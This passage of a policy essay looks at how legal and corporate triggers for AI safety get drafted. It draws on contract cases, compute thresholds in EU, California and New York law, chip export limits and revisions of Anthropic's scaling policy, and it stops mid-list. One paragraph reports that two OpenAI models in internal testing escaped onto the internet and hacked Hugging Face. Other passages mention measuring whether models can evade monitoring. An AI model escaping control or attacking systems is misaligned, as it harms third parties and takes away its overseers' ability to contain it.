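### A service charge that rises by 10% a year

English courts began to give more weight to purpose in the 1990s and later partly reversed that shift. In *Investors Compensation Scheme v West Bromwich Building Society* (1998), investors had transferred their claims to a compensation fund, except for "Any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" against the building society. Read literally, the exception would have left the fund with no claims against the society. Lord Hoffmann held that a contract means what it would convey to a reasonable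 person who knew the background, and that judges may conclude that the parties used the wrong words. The House of Lords in effect moved the bracket, so the investors kept only their claims to have their mortgages undone.

In *Rainy Sky v Kookmin Bank* (2011), shipbuyers had paid a builder in instalments, and a bank had guaranteed refunds. When the builder became insolvent, the bank argued that its guarantee didn't cover insolvency, which was when the buyers most needed it. The wording supported either reading, and the UK Supreme Court chose the one that made business sense.

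The same court set a limit in *Arnold v Britton* (2015). The tenants of 25 holiday chalets in south Wales had 99-year leases that charged £90 for services in the first year, "increasing thereafter by Ten Pounds per hundred" each year. Inflation was often above 10% when the landlord began granting such leases in the 1970s, so the increase may have looked sensible. Leases on other chalets at the site raised the charge by 10% every three years. The table applies both formulas to a lease that began in 1980. For illustration, the last column shows a charge that rises by 4% a year.

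| Year | 10% every year | 10% every three years | 4% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | £90 | £90 | £90 |
| 1990 | £233 | £120 | £133 |
| 2015 | £2,529 | £257 | £355 |
| 2040 | £27,403 | £605 | £947 |
| 2072 | £578,588 | £1,570 | £3,321 |

The clause also referred to "a proportionate part" of the landlord's expenses, so the tenants argued that the figure was a ceiling and that they owed only a fair share of the actual costs. Four of the five judges disagreed. Lord Neuberger accepted that commercial common sense can help a court choose between meanings, but only from the parties' perspective when they signed. A court should not use it to rescue somebody from a bargain that turned out badly. He allowed a narrow exception for events the parties plainly had not contemplated, if it is clear what they would have wanted. Lord Carnwath dissented because he thought the consequences too absurd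 for the parties to have intended.

Anyone in the 1970s could have found the problem by calculating the charge for the last year of the lease. Drafters of AI commitments should do the same calculation for any threshold that grows by a formula, and for any fixed threshold that the field is approaching.

In *Wood v Capita* (2017), Capita had bought an insurance broker whose sellers promised to cover losses from mis-selling that arose out of claims or complaints. The broker's own staff found that it had misled customers, and the company reported itself to the regulator and had to pay compensation. Because no customer had complained, the sellers owed nothing under that promise. Separate warranties might have covered the loss, but Capita had missed the deadline for using them. Lord Hodge wrote that judges use text and context together as tools, and that careful professional drafting gives the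 text more weight.

A safety policy that requires action only when an outside tester reports a danger has the same gap as Capita's contract, because the company will often find the danger first.

### The wrong kind of approval

In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, which was developing two surgical robots. J&J would pay $3.4 billion up front and up to $2.35 billion more, known as an earnout, if the robots reached ten milestones. Two milestones depended on sales. The other eight depended on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, and the parties specified "510(k) premarket notification" for each.

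A company gets a device through the 510(k) route by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with no equivalent can go through De Novo review, which usually takes longer and requires more data. The largest regulatory milestone, worth $400 million, required a robot called iPlatform to get 510(k) clearance for two abdominal operations by the end of 2021.

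In August 2019, four months after the purchase closed, the FDA told the companies that new robots like iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route for their first approval. It later confirmed that they could use De Novo review instead. J&J itself predicted a delay of about sixty days, and Auris had built five spare months into the schedule. Once approved through De Novo, iPlatform could serve as the existing equivalent for its own later 510(k) applications. J&J nevertheless wrote the value of the milestones down to zero in April 2020 and recorded a gain of about $984 million. It shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

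Auris's former shareholders sued in Delaware. In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, Vice Chancellor Will (2024) ruled for them on most points after a ten-day trial and awarded just over $1 billion. She found that J&J had broken its promise to make "commercially reasonable efforts" towards the milestones. J&J had made iPlatform compete with J&J's own robot, Verb, which diverted more than 80 Auris employees from their planned work. It then merged the two projects, although it expected this to cause a year's delay.

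J&J blamed the missed milestones partly on the change of route. Delaware courts read a covenant of good faith and fair dealing into every contract and can use it to fill a gap left by an event the parties did not foresee. Will held that the merger agreement had such a gap, because the parties had not provided for the closure of the 510(k) route. She filled it by requiring J&J to seek De Novo approval, which would count towards the $400 million.

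The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling in January 2026. LeGrow (2026) wrote for the court in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* that there was no gap to fill. The parties could have written "regulatory approval", but they repeatedly named one route, although De Novo review already existed. They had also let J&J consider "developments from the FDA" when deciding how much effort to make, which showed they knew the regulator might change course.

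LeGrow also found that the change was foreseeable. Four months before the signing, the FDA had told Auris that it was unclear whether the 510(k) route was appropriate for iPlatform, and the agency had publicly announced plans to modernise that route. The shareholders replied that everyone had regarded 510(k) as the only logical path. In LeGrow's view, this showed that a change was unlikely but still foreseeable.

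She relied on an earlier telephone case. A partner had agreed not to compete in "Cellular Service", which the contract defined by the licences that existed at the time. When the regulator later created a new class of licence for personal communications, the court refused to extend the ban to it.

J&J still lost most of the appeal. The five other iPlatform milestones that it had missed, worth $150 million each, also required 510(k) clearance, but iPlatform could still have obtained it once a first version had De Novo approval. J&J therefore had to seek De Novo approval as a step towards those payments, although the approval itself would not have earned the shareholders the $400 million. The trial court had multiplied each milestone by its estimated chance of success when the parties signed:

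- the $400 million milestone: 75% of $400 million, or $300 million
- the other five together: 80% of $750 million, or $600 million

The Supreme Court removed the $300 million and kept the $600 million. It also upheld damages for fraud over another milestone, which J&J's chief executive had presented as almost certain without mentioning a patient's death and an FDA inquiry. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

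The decision about the gap is harsh on Auris, since the trial court had found that the change of route made no material difference to iPlatform's cost or timing. But J&J could fairly say that it had never agreed to pay for a De Novo approval. The foreseeability test is worrying for drafters, because anyone who writes a commitment about AI in 2026 can foresee that a benchmark will saturate, that its publisher will revise it or that a regulator will redefine a term. A court that followed LeGrow would probably apply the words as written.

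*Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) therefore advises drafters to consider that a regulator might eliminate, replace or modify the approval they name, even if the possibility is remote.

The efforts clause held up much better, and AI developers could copy two parts of it. J&J had to match its usual practice for "priority medical device" products, and the court compared iPlatform with Velys, J&J's only such product. Auris had negotiated this benchmark, whereas the judge in the Falstaff case had to find one without help. J&J also promised not to act with the intention of avoiding an earnout payment, and not to consider the cost of the payments when making decisions. Calder could similarly promise not to withhold, weaken or delay a model in order to stay below 20 flaws.

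### Who should pay for precision

The legal scholars Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott made the best-known economic case for interpreting contracts between firms by their text in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003). A court that hears more evidence may make fewer mistakes, but the trial costs more. A firm with many contracts cares mainly about its average result, so it can tolerate mistakes that favor each side equally often. Firms that want a court to consider more evidence can say so in the contract.

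Suppose a company has 100 disputes worth $1 million each, and courts that read only the text decide one case in five wrongly, with each error equally likely to favor either side. The errors would typically leave the company within about $4.5 million of the total it would have reached with perfect judges. If each shorter trial saved the company $100,000, it would save $10 million.

Arthur Corbin, whose treatise Traynor cited, argued that a judge cannot know what a contract's words mean without knowing how the parties used them. In his view, excluding the surrounding facts saves money, but the judge may then enforce a contract that the parties never made. The Pacific Gas case supports him, since the two lower courts found opposite plain meanings in the same clause. However, his approach also gives a party that regrets its bargain more material for attacking it.

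An AI safety commitment fits Schwartz and Scott's assumptions poorly. Calder has only one such promise, and a missed trigger could do harm that no later false trigger would offset. Their argument works better for someone who makes many small bets, or for a developer that applies the same test to dozens of models with little at stake each time.

Scott and Triantis add that parties who leave a vague term for a court to interpret later can still shape the trial in advance, for example by agreeing who has to prove what.

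The Auris case shows how much work a later dispute can take. The parties produced more than 1.5 million documents and spent 78 days questioning witnesses under oath before trial, and more than five years passed between the complaint and the final judgment. LeGrow suggested the wording "510(k) or any successor or alternative pathway", which would have avoided the argument over the route.

J&J could have asked for a lower price in return for those words. Suppose both sides had seen a 10% chance that the FDA would close the 510(k) route, and a 50% to 75% chance that iPlatform would then succeed through De Novo review. The wider wording would have been worth $20 million to $30 million to Auris, and J&J could have asked for a price reduction of that size. Drafters sometimes leave a term narrow because the other side won't pay for a wider one, and a judge who widens it later gives one party a benefit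 it didn't pay for.

### How people read rules

In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) ran experiments with 5,794 people. They asked participants whether someone had broken a rule when the person's act violated its wording but not its purpose, or its purpose but not its wording. Across 15 countries, participants relied more on the wording than on the purpose, although the strength of this tendency varied a good deal. Legal experts relied on the wording more than laypeople did, because their moral view of the act influenced them less.

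In another experiment, pairs of participants who had an incentive to give the same answer but couldn't communicate followed the literal meaning more closely. The researchers suggest that people who disagree about a rule's purpose can still expect each other to know what its words mean. UMA's voters have a similar incentive because they earn money by matching the majority, so a drafter who wants a reading based on purpose should not pay judges for agreeing with each other.

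These experiments suggest that employees and outsiders who read Calder's policy separately will mostly expect Calder to act at 20 flaws. If Calder intends the policy's purpose to override that number, it should say so before a model reaches 20. The experiments used everyday rules and imaginary offenders, so they don't show how people would read a technical threshold. They also don't show that the literal answer is better.

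### A promise with nobody on the other side

All these doctrines assume that a contract exists. Under section 224 of the Restatement, an event counts as a condition only if it qualifies a duty under an existing contract. The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI met that requirement, but a safety policy that a company publishes usually doesn't, because nobody has given the company anything in return for it. If the company doesn't act when its own trigger is met, there may be no one who can sue for breach. Laws against misleading customers or investors might still apply, but a court would then decide whether the company had deceived somebody, not whether the promised action was due. A bettor has a clear opponent but may also have no remedy, because courts in many places refuse to enforce bets.

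A judge who looks for a contract's purpose is looking for something both parties wanted, but a voluntary policy has only one author. In 2031 Calder could describe its 2026 purpose in whatever way excused it from acting, and no other party would have negotiation notes to contradict it. Calder might not even need to argue about the words, because a company can usually rewrite its own policy, while a party to a contract needs the other side's consent.

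The court in *Joyner* rejected the rule of interpreting doubtful words against their author, but that rule fits this situation better than most. Courts use it because the author had the chance to protect itself and may have left the meaning obscure on purpose. Calder chose every word of its policy, so an outside reader has good reason to resolve doubts against it, though Calder doesn't have to accept the result.

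Calder can supply the missing party by putting the promise into a contract with a large customer, an insurer or a non-profit. That party could pay for the commitment in return for the right to enforce it and to veto any change. The contract would need to state what happens on breach, since a customer might struggle to prove that it lost money because nobody read an edit. An order requiring Calder to start reading the edits would be more useful than damages.

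## Laws that start from a number

Unlike a voluntary safety policy, a law binds a company until lawmakers change it. This makes it more dependable but slower to correct when it contains the wrong number. Laws in the European Union, California and New York all start from a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They differ in who can correct the result when the threshold covers the wrong models.

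### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Applying that definition takes judgement, so the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the affected party shows otherwise.

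The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the class. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 link this argument to the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a developer that spent 2 × 10^25 operations on a badly designed model could try to show that it performs no better than models trained with far less computation.

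The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII to the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, requires it to consider the model's size, training data, computation, types of input and output, test results, autonomy and number of users. The annex also contains a second presumption, that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so no single one is decisive.

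The Commission decides in either case, and the number mainly determines who has to make the case. Above 10^25, the developer has to show that its model is harmless, which is reasonable because the developer holds most of the evidence. Below 10^25, the Commission has to notice the model and justify designating it, unless the developer reports that it has high-impact capabilities.

The law has two weak points. First, a developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, but Article 52 gives no similar right to a developer that exceeded the threshold and failed to rebut the presumption. Second, high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the most advanced models.

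Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, including better algorithms. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law, amended other parts of the AI Act but left the 10^25 threshold and both articles unchanged. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, its AI Office can demand access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

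### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate its training computation before it starts. For the usual kind of language model, the number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

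Suppose Calder trains a model with 120 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13), or 8.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. Calder then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. If that takes another 20% of the original computation, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 and the presumption applies, but if it takes 15%, the total is 9.9 × 10^24 and the presumption does not apply.

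The rules for which computation counts therefore matter as much as the threshold. The Commission's guidelines include training after the main run and the computation used to generate artificial training data. They accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure for Calder's model could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.35 × 10^25. For models near the threshold, the criterion is much less exact than it looks in the statute.

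The formula is also easy to misapply to models that use only some of their parameters at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters but used 37 billion for each token, and that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate uses the 37 billion and comes to 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the European threshold, while using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far above it. V3 was among the strongest openly available models when it came out, but because its estimate was below the threshold, a European regulator concerned about it would have had to rely on the capabilities test or on designation.

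The guidelines also set a much lower threshold for treating a model as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model qualifies if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. Developers of such models have lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller, more efficient variant still counts if the larger model behind it met the test, so a developer can't avoid these duties by shrinking a model after training.

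### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets a compute threshold ten times Europe's and adds a revenue test. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

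The revenue test has a different purpose from the compute threshold. It tracks which companies can afford to comply, not how dangerous their models are. A company with $100 million in revenue and a very capable model has the lighter duties, however dangerous the model is. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. That version also allowed the state's Attorney General to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power and told the Department of Technology to send them annual recommendations instead.

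New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses nearly the same test as California's law. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a requirement that the developer had spent $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

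The next table applies the European and Californian tests to four imaginary developers, each of which has trained only one model. New York's coverage of large developers follows California's.

| Training operations | Developer's revenue | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | $2 billion | Covered if its capabilities match the leading models or the Commission designates it | Not covered |
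| 6 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Lighter duties |
| 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Full duties |

Under California's law, the number of operations used to train a model determines whether it is covered, and no argument can change the result. This makes the law easy to apply, and developers know before training whether it will cover their model. California counts both integer and floating-point operations. The European article mentions only floating-point operations, which leaves a small loophole for anyone who can train a model with integers.

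### Strong models below the line

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data showing that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. An Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports. A commenter there points out that the largest Claude models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

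The effect on SB 53 depends on whether one considers the company or the model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definition of a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Anthropic is therefore a frontier developer if it has ever started a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations, and the definition has no provision for losing that status. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million.

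But the main duties concern frontier models, and each model has to meet the threshold itself. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer's published safety framework has to cover its frontier models. On the ordinary reading, Anthropic has no duty to publish a report for a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, even if it is the most capable model in the world at the time. A competitor that was equally efficient and never started a run above the threshold would have no duties under the Act, whatever its revenue.

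This is a missed trigger, judged by the law's stated purpose. The statute, as reprinted by Counsel Stack, requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A court probably couldn't use that requirement to broaden the definition, because the requirement only guides the department's advice and the definition contains an exact figure. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Even if the legislature acts on them that year, a new definition would ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

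The European threshold of 10^25 works better. The figure "under 10^26" doesn't show which Claude models are also under 10^25. But the European threshold still covers any model between the two figures, and a leading model below both still meets the capabilities test.

California could lower its threshold to Europe's 10^25 operations, but the new threshold might soon be outdated. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that now takes 10^26 operations will take 10^25 in about two years, or in 15 months if they cut it to a sixth. Each reduction in the threshold would also cover more old or inefficient models that are harmless. Europe can exempt such models individually, but no official in California has that power.

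A developer can also pass both of California's tests and have nothing to report. In July 2026, two OpenAI models under internal testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident triggered no duty under SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Companies must generally report a loss of control when it leads to injury or damage (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53*).

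OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could raise smaller rivals' costs and so protect OpenAI from them, but he also thought such protections might be necessary. The revenue test would limit the effect on smaller rivals if legislators kept it for the new duties. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

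### Chips built to fit under a limit

Anthropic had commercial reasons to train its models with less computing, and there is no sign that it was trying to stay below California's threshold. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, did design products to stay under a legal limit.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score was trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The rate was a sensible condition because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together, and including it spared fast gaming chips, which don't need such links.

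Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400. It later slowed the links on the newer H100 too and sold that version as the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed, GB per second | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
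|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The H800 scored more than three times the level that the rule was meant to keep out of China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them, and its engineers worked hard to get around the slow links.

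In October 2023, a year after the first rule, the Commerce Department dropped the condition on link speed. It also added a measure of processing score per square millimetre of chip, so that buyers couldn't assemble the restricted computing power from many small chips. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, as well as the RTX 4090, a chip for gaming computers. Nvidia soon offered a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090 in China too.

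Nvidia then designed the H20. For a chip of its density, the lowest restricted tier began at a score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368, about 1% less. Its fast links and large memory made it useful for running models that were already trained. In April 2025 the government stopped relying on the published figures and told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Three months later it told Nvidia it would grant the licences.

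Nvidia obeyed the law throughout. The rule set an exact limit on what it could sell, and a company with customers waiting will sell up to that limit. Nvidia adapted to the 2022 rule within weeks, but revising the rule took a year. Officials who can demand a licence for a particular chip are harder to design around, but their decisions are harder to predict, and the H20 reversal probably had as much to do with trade negotiations as with the chip. A drafter who publishes an exact limit should expect products just under it and decide in advance who can respond and how fast.

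### Should a law count operations at all?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best-known case for basing laws on the amount of computation used to train a model. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate the figure before training, when no model exists to test, and outsiders can check it to some extent from chips and electricity. Computing is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without the law having to list them. Heim and Koessler propose the threshold as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They don't think it should determine by itself which safeguards a model needs.

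Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and the Llama model 7.2 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. A developer can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer, neither of which adds to the training total. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, such as a percentile of current models, combined with other measures of risk.

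A moving threshold has problems of its own. A developer couldn't be sure before training whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on what its competitors trained in the meantime. A regulator would need every developer's figures to calculate the percentile. The law would also cover the top 5% of models even in a year when none of them was dangerous.

Kaplan's disclosure supports Hooker on the main point in dispute. A filter can let through many harmless models, because somebody examines them afterwards, but it fails if the dangerous ones never reach the examiner. Heim and Koessler's practical arguments still hold, especially the one about timing, since nobody can run a capability test on a model that doesn't exist yet. The evidence from 2026 favours Europe's approach, which uses a compute threshold but also lets somebody act on a model below it. It is hard to defend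 using 10^26 operations as the only test of whether the law covers a model.

### The proposals of 2026

In 2026, AI companies have proposed other numbers, mostly for slowing the development of models that help build their successors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Under this plan, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. A laboratory would have to stop at a numerical limit, but would apparently judge for itself when it could continue.

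Loss is closer to ability than a count of operations is, because better algorithms reduce it, but it leaves out any improvement made after pretraining. Three Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to figures from Kaplan that Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety risks. Nvidia responded to US export limits in a similar way, by designing the A800 chip to stay under them.

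Anthropic would rather combine measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new models AI does. These would be harder to game than loss, but it would also be harder to say when a combination of them had crossed a threshold. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and follow the measurements. Their tasks don't include stopping a training run, so their influence would depend on what the public or a government did with their reports.

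In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer with a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The length of the wait can be checked mechanically, but the wait applies only if someone judges the model to be "much stronger".

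A test score would make the decision mechanical, but a developer could avoid every wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the law required a wait whenever a model scored at least 8 points more than its predecessor on Anthropic's index. Sonnet 3.6 scored 3 points more than Sonnet 3.5, and Sonnet 3.7 scored 7 points more than Sonnet 3.6, so neither would have triggered a wait despite a combined gain of 10 points. The drafter can prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait. If that had been Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7 would have triggered a wait. The index would still need an owner other than the company whose models are tested.

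The wait also has to be long enough for someone to use it. If outside evaluators need 30 days to gain access and 45 to run their tests, a 60-day wait ends before they finish, while a 90-day wait leaves them 15 days to persuade somebody to act. Amodei's range includes both lengths.

Anthropic took a different approach in a draft bill that it had been circulating in the US Congress and that Politico published in October. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite the wording on state laws.

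A court is the most independent judge in any of these proposals, and a developer has good reason to want a court's protection from a government that could block its product for political reasons. But the government would have difficulty proving that harm is imminent, because most of the evidence would be inside the company. The "imminent" standard is also hard to meet when a model's main danger is that it helps build a more dangerous one next year, because the model may already have contributed to the harm by the time the harm is close.

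Congress could leave the decision to a court but shift the burden of proof, as the 10^25 threshold does in Europe. For example, if outside evaluators found that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, the law could presume a catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to persuade the judge that its safeguards were good enough. The government would still have to make the full case against any model the evaluators had not flagged.

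## Applying a trigger inside a company: Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold

Under the European law, a developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, which decides whether to accept any argument for an exemption. Anthropic answers to no such authority for its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote the policy, can amend it by a decision of its board, and determines when a trigger has been met. One trigger concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. That trigger's history is unusually easy to follow because Anthropic publishes every version of the policy and METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining the company's internal data.

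### Fixed intervals and a sixfold buffer

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first version, from September 2023, set numerical limits on testing. Anthropic had to test for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months in any case. Effective compute is the number of training operations adjusted for better algorithms, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice the operations. The tests also had to show that a model would need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. This left a margin of safety, because after a fourfold increase, when the next test fell due, reaching the danger level would still take at least 1.5 times as much effective compute.

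In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.
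- The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic thought that all four failures posed minimal risk. The three-day delay probably did the least harm, and it is the easiest to prove because that only requires comparing two dates. The missing buffer was more serious because it was supposed to make the gaps between tests safe. Anthropic explained that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. The company had specified a figure it couldn't measure, so it could have met every deadline without knowing how close its models were to danger.

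The second version, published at the same time, relaxed both limits. It doubled the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and it replaced the buffer with informal estimates. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold. The change is defensible because predefined tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, but it left outsiders with much less to check.

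This version introduced a threshold for AI research and development (R&D), covering models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split it in two. The lower, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

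Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own, and how it had reduced them. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. When a promised action takes little more effort than arguing over whether it is due, it is better to act. That works for a report, but it would be much more burdensome if the promised action were a pause in training.

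Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3, giving competition as the main reason. The earlier policy had committed the company to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argued that if only one developer paused to do this, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3 therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

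It also argued that nobody could yet say which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. This argument is separate from the one about competition, which concerns what a company should do once a trigger is met. Anthropic could have weakened the promised action and kept an exact trigger, or kept the action and let somebody judge when it was required.

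In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to how AI companies treat such thresholds. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. If a model stays below the threshold but is obviously dangerous, he expects the developer to act as though it had crossed. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, and he thinks their main release decisions have been good so far. But he wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to dismiss the crossing.

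The policy's history offers some support for Mowshowitz's first prediction. The 2023 version required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate itself and operate autonomously at a certain level. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this level didn't require those safeguards and turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing. That may have been the correct technical judgement, but it is also what Mowshowitz would expect from a company that treats a written threshold as advice.

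### What counts as double

The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has a single threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic can find that it has crossed in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four parts:

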